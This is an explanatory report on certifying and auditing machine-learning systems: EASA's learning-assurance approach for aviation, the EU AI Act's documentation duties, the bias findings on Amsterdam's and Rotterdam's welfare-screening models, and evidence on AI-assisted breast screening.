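Industry experts are writing a matching standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to give companies a detailed procedure to follow. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the expected publication date and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, described the standard as still under development.

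### What tracing does for ordinary software

Suppose an aircraft must sound an alarm if it descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. A programmer writes a few lines of code for this requirement, and a reviewer traces the link in both directions. The reviewer looks for requirements with no code, which mean that a function is missing, and for code with no requirement, which might do something nobody asked for. Testers then run tests based on the requirements and record which parts of the code ran, a measure called structural coverage. If no test reaches a branch of the program, either a test is missing or the branch shouldn't be there.

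In Tate's terms, tracing from requirements to code supports the performance claim, and tracing from code back to requirements supports the avoidance claim. Neither direction works for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. If the jam camera scores jars by the angle of the lid, there is no separate line of code for a reviewer to find and no unexecuted branch for a tester to notice.

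### The steps of learning assurance

EASA defines learning assurance as all the planned and systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data (generalisation) and cope with disturbed inputs (robustness). Developers can't trace the weights, so they trace the data and decisions that produced them.

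| Step | Record it should leave | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions | Every relevant condition and its permitted range | All three |
| Set data requirements | Measurable criteria for completeness, accuracy and labelling | Performance |
| Manage the data | Where each example came from, who labelled it, how the team prepared it, and which dataset it belongs to | Performance |
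| Train the model | The data, settings and tools behind each version | Performance and avoidance |
| Verify the trained model | Performance targets, and results on independent data and on disturbed or unfamiliar inputs | Performance and avoidance |
| Verify the implementation | Every conversion made for the aircraft's computer, and evidence that the model still behaves the same | Performance and avoidance |
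| Monitor it in service | Performance indicators, deviations, incidents and changes | All three |

A learned component's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is permitted to operate. For a camera, these might include ranges of light levels, weather and distances. The domain matters for all of Tate's claims because it determines what counts as using the system correctly. Without a written rule on whether a landing aid may operate in snow, nobody can decide whether a failure in snow counts against the system or the pilot who used it.

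Developers need to check the implementation separately because they train a model on powerful computers and install it on a much smaller one. To make it fit, they may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which changes nearly every weight slightly. Test results from the training computers don't automatically apply to the converted model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers to concentrate on the frozen model that will fly rather than rely on proof that the training software works.

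EASA also does not permit models to learn during operation in certified environments, according to its statement to the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*. Developers may retrain the model on the ground and install the update through a documented change process. If the aircraft's computer changes, they must also work out which steps to repeat.

### Putting a number on generalisation

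EASA wants developers to state a quantified limit on how much worse a model may do on new data, known as a generalisation bound. The simplest bound comes from a test on data that played no part in training. If the model makes errors on a fraction e of n independent test examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

e + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 examples, a measured error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.012, so the true rate is at most 2.2%. This bound is loose, and an exact calculation lowers it to about 1.2%.

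A bound computed from the training data would save developers from collecting a separate test set, but it must allow for every network that training could have picked. Training picks the network that fits those examples best, so a low error on them could be a coincidence. If there are N possible networks, ln(1/δ) becomes ln N + ln(1/δ). A network with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, about the size of one ACAS Xu network, can take 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ different forms, so ln N is about 288,000. With 10,000 training examples, the second term is then 3.8, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 58 million examples. Researchers have tighter ways to measure a network's complexity, but for large networks the resulting bounds are rarely close to those from a separate test.

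In practice, the test on independent data therefore provides most of the evidence. As with the jam camera, an assessor needs the data records to judge whether the test data were a fair sample, here of the operational design domain. This is probably the best argument for keeping the records.

### Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to find out why a model produced an output and have time to study it. This kind relies partly on recordings from the system in service, which the operator and manufacturer also use to monitor safety. Operational explainability is for pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to know within seconds how far to rely on an output. A list of influential pixels might help an engineer find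 a shortcut the model has learned, but a pilot on final approach would probably find it more useful to be told that the camera can't detect the runway.

The techniques for engineers include heat maps for vision systems, which have the weaknesses that the X-ray studies exposed. EASA doesn't require complete insight into a model, however. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that developers are expected to add other safety measures where nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Read literally, that would rule out most neural networks. The two disagree over whether someone must understand how the component works, or whether it is enough to know when it fails and to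 have another safeguard ready.

How much a pilot or controller needs to understand depends on what the system does. EASA sorts systems by the division of work between person and machine:

- **Level 1, assistance:** the system helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2, human-AI teaming:** the system makes some decisions or takes some actions itself while a person oversees it.
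- **Level 3, advanced automation:** the system operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

A Level 0 covers data analysis that has no direct user and no link to a decision.

The concept paper's chapter on human factors covers operational explainability, teamwork between people and AI, interface design, and how errors and failures are handled. EASA told the September conference that a person placed "in the loop" also needs a workable role, which includes training, clear responsibility, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover. EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic when something abnormal happens. These requirements directly address the employment claim. Tate's self-driving car, which needs sudden action from a bored driver, would have trouble meeting them.

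The first issue of the industry standard, ED-324, excludes human factors, so a company could follow every step of it and still have no evidence for the employment claim. EUROCAE is drafting a separate report on human factors, with a target date of December 2026.

### The evidence for a landing aid

The concept paper includes use cases to which EASA has applied parts of the guidance. One is visual landing guidance, which EASA studied with the company Daedalean. Such a system finds the runway in camera images and helps the pilot line up with it. The requirements and numbers below are invented to show what kind of evidence the steps would produce.

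Suppose the operational design domain covers daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, paved runways and any position of the sun. A low sun behind the runway can dazzle the camera, so the developers write a data requirement that the test set must contain at least 2,000 images with the sun low and close to the runway's direction, from at least 40 airports that supplied no training images.

The flight logs give the time, position and heading for every image, so a reviewer can calculate where the sun was. The data records show 2,340 suitable images from 43 airports, none of which appears in the training set, and a second person has checked a sample of the labels. Although the images appear to meet the requirement, 1,900 of them come from only four airports, all with dark asphalt, which makes them much weaker evidence than their number suggests. The test score would not have revealed this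 gap, but the records do, so the reviewer can ask for more flights over pale concrete.

After the team fills the gap, the trained network locates the runway in 99.2% of the low-sun images. Once converted to run on the aircraft's computer, it locates the runway in 98.1% of the same images. Because the team recorded both results, it can tell that the conversion caused the drop and does not waste time collecting more data.

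An operator-facing requirement might be that the display removes its guidance and alerts the pilot within one second whenever the network can't locate the runway reliably. Software test logs can show that the alert appears in time, but not how the pilot responds. For that, the company needs a simulator trial with typical pilots who did not help develop the system. If 60 pilots each fly one approach with a sudden failure, and all of them land by eye or abandon the approach, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most about one pilot in twenty would respond wrongly. The company also has to record the pilots' training, since the result may not apply to pilots with less.

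The trial should also include failures that trigger no alert. If the network identifies a taxiway as the runway with high confidence, the guidance stays on the screen. Testing whether pilots notice this error is a more demanding test of the employment claim than testing whether they respond to an alarm.

### Does a sound process show a safe product?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluating the finished model. The objection has merit because developers can follow every step, record everything and still build an unsafe system. If no one thought of runways partly covered in snow, the operational design domain may not mention them, the data requirements won't cover them, and the records will be complete despite the omission.

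Bezzecchi and colleagues list what the FAA wants to know about the model itself:

- how closely its output matches the expected output
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- what error to expect when it makes predictions
- how much statistical confidence its output deserves
- how far the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs

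An applicant would turn these into requirements for the particular system, then show that the installed version meets them.

The two authorities differ less than this suggests. EASA also requires tests on independent data and checks of robustness, and nobody can judge the last item on the FAA's list without seeing the data. The FAA has asked for process records too. In a trial project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company gave the FAA its test results and described the network's design, operating conditions, data collection and training. Based on this information, the FAA agreed on how Collins could show compliance. This account comes from Cofer, who works for Collins. The project was also deliberately easy, since a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation without much danger.

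Defenders of process evidence can reply that it reduces how much testing has to establish. In Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation, engineers who are 95% sure that a system contains no dangerous faults get ten times as much from each hour of testing. Decades of experience support that kind of confidence in conventional software, but there is little experience with learned components, so an assessor has no good basis for choosing 95% over, say, 60%. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on a 2021–2024 research project, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

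The regulators' caution is consistent with this. Aviation engineers grade components from A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, whose failure doesn't affect safety. EASA won't accept learned components of grade A or B at first, and the first issue of ED-324 excludes them too. Grade C corresponds to failures with major effects, which on large airliners should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that figure, and a hundred copies could complete them in about four months. Testing alone could therefore come close to establishing safety at the lower grades, though not for catastrophic failures, so an assessor of lower-grade components doesn't have to place much trust in the development process.

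Developers can also rely less on the learned component by adding the kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The landing aid could use satellite navigation to compare the runway in the camera image with the runway's charted position, and remove the guidance if the two are more than 50 metres apart. This would catch most cases where the aid mistakes a taxiway for the runway, including those with causes the developers never considered. The guard has to be independent, because sun glare that misled the first network could also mislead a second one that used the same camera. EASA accepts such measures for the risk that remains after learning assurance, but not as a replacement for learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that being part of a larger system does not by itself lower a learned component's assurance grade.

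### The AI Act's documentation and oversight duties

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires similar records for high-risk AI in many other fields. It places most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed. The provider must also equip the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

| Provision | What the provider must do | Closest part of EASA's approach |
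|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date | Records of data, training and verification |
| Article 12 | Build in automatic logging of events | Data recording for monitoring and investigations |
| Article 13 | Tell deployers how accurate the system is, where its limits are and how to interpret its output | Operational design domain; operational explainability |
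| Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it | Human factors |

The technical file described in Annex IV includes the main design choices and assumptions, the origin and selection of the training data, the labelling and cleaning procedures, and signed and dated test reports. These records would give an assessor much of the evidence for the performance claim and some for the avoidance claim, but the annex sets no required level of confidence and has no equivalent of EASA's quantified generalisation bound.

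Articles 13 and 14 relate to the employment claim. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Instructions can describe this tendency, but they don't show that anyone resists it. Showing that requires a trial with users, as with the landing aid.

These articles don't apply directly to aircraft equipment. Instead, Article 108 amended the EU's basic aviation law to require the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards such rules.

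An amendment that began as the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) has postponed the duties for fields that the AI Act covers directly. According to a timeline from the software company IntuitionLabs, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Neither date is a deadline for avionics manufacturers to meet Articles 11 to 14, because their duties depend on when the EU completes the aviation rules. Until then, EASA uses the concept paper to set conditions for each project.

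## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: wide access and a decision not to deploy

The high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act include deciding who receives public benefits. Before the Act's duties applied, Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check for part of that job, picking out welfare applications to investigate. Journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examined it with the city's help and published their findings in 2025. The case mostly concerns Tate's avoidance claim. The undesired behaviour is discrimination, meaning that harmless applicants from some groups face more suspicion than those from others.

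A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in an MIT Technology Review article available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first reading. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed, and it forecast savings of €2.4 million a year.

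The city also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. Dutch authorities, who used an algorithm to build risk profiles, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

### A model made of curves

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. It gives each feature its own curve, and the curve's height at an applicant's value is the number of points that feature adds or subtracts. In general form,

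ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the risk score, β₀ a starting value, fᵢ the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ an optional term for a pair of features that matter in combination. A reader can plot each fᵢ as a line and each fᵢⱼ as a coloured grid.

Training starts with a flat curve for each feature and cycles through the features one at a time. At each step, the program fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only that feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. This produces thousands of trees, but all the trees for one feature add up to a single curve.

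Smart Check had 15 features, including earlier benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. In an invented example, an applicant starts at −0.4 and gets +0.5 for earlier applications, +0.3 for assets, +0.2 for addresses and −0.1 for everything else. Her total of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.62, so the model flags her. Without the points for addresses she would score 0.57 and still be flagged, but without those for earlier applications she would score 0.50 and would not be flagged. This breakdown is exact, unlike one from LIME, which only approximates a model.

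The best-known example of what such curves can reveal comes from medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues trained an earlier version of this model type to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk. In the 1990s, researchers had found the same pattern in readable rules learned from the same data. They decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients because it might have learned this and other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. With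 the readable model, Caruana and colleagues could remove or redraw the asthma term.

Doctors recognised the fault because they already knew about asthma, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how many points a third address should add to a welfare applicant's score. Smart Check's curves also couldn't show directly whether the model was harder on migrants or women, because nationality and gender were not among its features. Other features can correlate with both, and measuring the effect of those correlations requires data on real applicants.

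### What the city and the journalists could see

Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for comparable files elsewhere, but Amsterdam disclosed its code and documents at once. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists sent tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

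| Access | Who had it | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Several versions of the model, with code | City and journalists | The features, and how each one changes a score |
| About 3,400 past investigations used for training | City; journalists saw totals | Over half carried the label "investigation-worthy", a judgement the city admitted was subjective |
| Design documents and bias reports | City and journalists | The aims, the chosen measure of fairness and the attempted correction |
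| Outcomes by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood | City; journalists saw totals | Which groups the model wrongly flagged more often, before and during the pilot |

The arrangement required Lighthouse Reports to trust the city, which could have invented the totals. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that it had, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But officials could not reproduce their own division of the data into training and test sets, and some figures for the corrected model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. These discrepancies did not change the overall findings, but they show that even a cooperative developer may not keep good enough records to repeat its own tests.

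### Counting wrongful flags

A natural measure of discrimination is the wrongful-flag rate, the share of harmless applicants whom the model flags. An applicant is "harmless" if their application did not need investigating. Lighthouse uses the standard term, false positive rate. An invented example with two groups shows how the wrongful-flag rate compares with other measures.

| | Group A | Group B |
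|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Need investigation | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless | 800 | 900 |
| Rightly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 80/800 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 80/1,000 = 8% | 90/1,000 = 9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 80/240 = 33% | 90/170 = 53% |

The model is fair by the first measure, and it finds 80% of the problem applications in each group. But a flag on someone in group B is much more likely to be wrong, simply because fewer people in that group need investigating.

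When the groups differ in this way, an imperfect model can't make all the error rates equal at once, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. Lighthouse slightly overstates this when it writes that narrowing the gap on one measure is mathematically certain to widen it on another. If the model rightly flagged 80 people in group A and 90 in group B, both groups could have the same wrongful-flag rate and the same share of flags that are wrong, but the model would miss 60% of the problem applications in A and only 10% in B.

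Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought the share of flags that were wrong was too much a measure of efficiency. The choice of measure considerably changed how serious the bias looked. Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model are below.

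| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off by the city's measure and 70% worse off by the wrongful-flag rate. The second gap is larger because that rate counts only harmless people, who made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group (the figures imply about 40%, against 53% of the Dutch group). The last measure makes the model look biased against Dutch applicants instead. All of these figures depend on investigators' judgements of who was harmless, and those judgements may have been biased.

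### The first test, the correction and the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

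The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few developers do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the first model and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct it, the team reweighted the training data. Problem applications from people with a non-Western nationality counted for less in training, and harmless ones counted for more. For Western nationalities it was the other way round. In the standard version of this method, the weight is

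(share of the group × share of the label) / (share of people with both).

Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy". Each labelled non-Western applicant then gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5)/0.3 = 0.83, and each labelled Western applicant gets (0.5 × 0.5)/0.2 = 1.25. After weighting, half of each group carries the label, so features that merely reveal nationality are less useful in training. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on the same type of model, instead adds a fairness goal to the training itself.

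After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants in the existing data had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, the public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, the city said the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city had not checked how the model treated parents. Lighthouse found that full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged before the correction, and that the gap grew afterwards.

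The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The accounts of the pilot conflict. According to MIT Technology Review, a caseworker reviewed the same applications in parallel, whereas Lighthouse says the model replaced the old process, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Without a parallel review, any comparison with caseworkers would have to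 use data from an earlier period, which might explain some of the disagreement about performance.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the gap between men and women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of all applicants, a 22% gap would be much less likely to arise by chance. Either way, the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination, as its own condition for continuing required.

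In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed to his decision the following April. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why the earlier evidence did not predict the pilot

The model's curves did not change between the end of testing and the start of the pilot, but its wrongful-flag rate also depends on who applies. If a rule flags everyone with three addresses, and a larger share of harmless Dutch applicants have three than before, the rate for Dutch applicants rises even though the model is the same. As with the X-ray classifiers, test results from one set of people did not carry over to another.

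One difference between the training data and normal operation was visible in advance. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance of a problem in data where half the cases are problems, or odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. If only 7% of real applications are problems, those odds are multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives about 0.10, or a 9% chance. With 0.56 as its threshold, the model would flag many harmless people for investigation. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved this part of the problem.

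Lighthouse finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause. The way the city selected the model may have contributed. The team knew the project would end if it couldn't remove the bias, so only a version that passed the test could reach the pilot. A version can pass partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new applicants. The correction also addressed only nationality and could shift errors onto other groups, as it did with parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting might still leave people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women, worse off, and that this would be hard to detect.

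### Rotterdam: the model without the outcomes

Rotterdam's earlier system was much less readable. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores each year. The model combined 500 decision trees with up to nine tests each and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Because one tree can test several features, the effect of a feature depends on the person's other characteristics, and no single curve describes it.

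Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and, after long negotiations, the trained model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in the source code of a web page with charts. The journalists made copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic, for example one copy in which all the recipients were men and another in which they were all women, and compared the model's scores.

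People with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. When the journalists gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when it scored everyone as a single Dutch man. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. The developers had written a test for overrepresented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

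This audit revealed a lot about a model that nobody could read, because its inputs included gender and language and the journalists could change them. But they had no labels showing who had broken the rules, so they could not calculate a wrongful-flag rate for any group. In Amsterdam they had totals by outcome but no individual records. They needed outcomes most there, because the city had removed the sensitive inputs. An auditor looking for discrimination in such a model would learn more from outcomes by group than from reading the model without them.

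Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, before this audit. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed outside auditors had found that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. Raising those objections required much less access than the journalists later had.

### Whether the city should have built it

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city to abandon Smart Check in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead but dropped variables such as age in response to the council's advice. De Zwart recommended stopping in November 2023 because he thought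 unequal treatment was an unavoidable risk and the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it.

A model that halved the number of needless investigations would have weakened the complaint about proportion. But de Zwart also questions whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do. Test results can't settle that question. Smart Check would be open to this objection even if it satisfied all three of Tate's claims, because they take the system's intended job as given. Amnesty International takes a similar position and called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling by governments, as van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International*. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without protected characteristics.

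Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. He doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system. But the council's distrust may be common among the people such systems affect. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary of a study on attitudes to AI in welfare decisions, people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, and a right of appeal raises recipients' trust only slightly.

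The best argument on the city's side is that the discrimination continued after the pilot ended. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against the same groups as the model in the pilot. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold a model to a higher standard than those caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates, and says the council always said so. She thinks the city should respond by changing how it treats applicants, not by automating its suspicion of them. De Zwart suggests an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would make mistakes too, but a wrong flag could mean an unnecessary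 letter instead of a home visit.

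## AI in breast screening: evidence from outcomes in use

Amsterdam tested its model on past applications, but the results of the live pilot then contradicted those tests. Breast screening has far more evidence from live use, including a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, and almost none of it required access to a model's internals. The screening research also provides good evidence on Tate's employment claim, because the researchers measured how well radiologists and software worked together.

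Women without symptoms have breast X-rays, called mammograms, every year or two. A radiologist reads the images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom radiologists recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they don't recall. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every examination, while in the US usually only one does.

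### Computer-aided detection in the laboratory and in the clinic

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a mammogram that might be cancer and leaves the decision to the radiologist. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and early experiments were encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD, including 31 cancers that had been missed at an earlier screening. On average, they identified 42% of these cancers with CAD and 32% without it, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy cases instead of 17%. Across all readings, CAD led to 58 more correct detections and 118 more false alarms.

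In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms. To find out whether women benefited, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities between 2003 and 2009. The study used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, and adjusted for differences such as age and the time since the last mammogram.

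| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Only the last row shows a significant difference. It compares the same radiologists with and without CAD, so differences in skill between CAD users and non-users can't explain the result. However, the study was observational, and radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup. They estimate that CAD costs US healthcare more than $400 million a year.

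Tate cites this study as an example of a system working in controlled experiments but failing with the people meant to use it. He writes that patient outcomes were worse in some cases, which goes a little further than the evidence, because the study counted missed cancers and false alarms but did not follow the women afterwards.

### Why the benefit disappeared

One proposed cause of CAD's lost benefit is the laboratory effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Tate credits the idea to Gur and colleagues (2008), who had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. On average, they had done better in the clinic. If readers miss more in a laboratory, CAD has more mistakes to correct there than in practice. This makes the laboratory effect a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the lost benefit the effect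 caused.

A second cause is that cancer is rare. In the 2003 experiment, about a quarter of the cases were cancers. CAD marked the cancer in 16 of these 31 cases and put marks on 73 of the 89 healthy cases, or about five marked healthy cases for every cancer it marked. Among the American women, only about 5 examinations in 1,000 involved cancer. If CAD marked cases at the same rates here, it would mark more than 300 healthy cases for every cancer it marked. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer. A radiologist who has dismissed so many marks will probably dismiss the next one too, even if it is correct.

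Radiologists may also be less vigilant when CAD marks nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion without calcium deposits abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. This effect could explain how CAD lowers sensitivity, since the software can make readers miss cancers they would have found alone.

Lack of practice is a less likely cause, because the results did not change when Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. They still think that proper training in how to use the marks might help, which is different from long experience with the software.

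### When the suggestion is wrong

CAD only marks places, but newer programs can also suggest a verdict on the whole examination. That creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this on 27 radiologists. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category on the standard scale, which runs from normal to highly suspicious. They saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

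| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists got about twice as many mammograms right as the others, but still fewer than half. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that exaggerated the danger.

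The experiment shows that radiologists can't be counted on to correct the software's mistakes, though many plans for human oversight assume they can be. But its figures don't predict the harm in a real clinic. A wrong category is not always a missed cancer, the invented system was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the very experienced group had only five members. The laboratory effect applies here too, because no patient depended on the answers.

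### How the MASAI trial used the software

Countries with double reading can also use software to replace one of the two radiologists. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues reviewed the research on the older software in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (2012) and found too little evidence to answer the question. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) addressed a similar question with a newer system, Transpara 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The company had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries.

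Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. After the X-ray, a computer randomly assigns the woman to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI.
2. In the AI group, Transpara gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers calibrated the scale so that each score covers about a tenth of all examinations.
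3. One radiologist reads an examination with a score of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read one with a score of 10.
4. The radiologist first reads the images without marks. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then switches on marks that highlight suspicious places.
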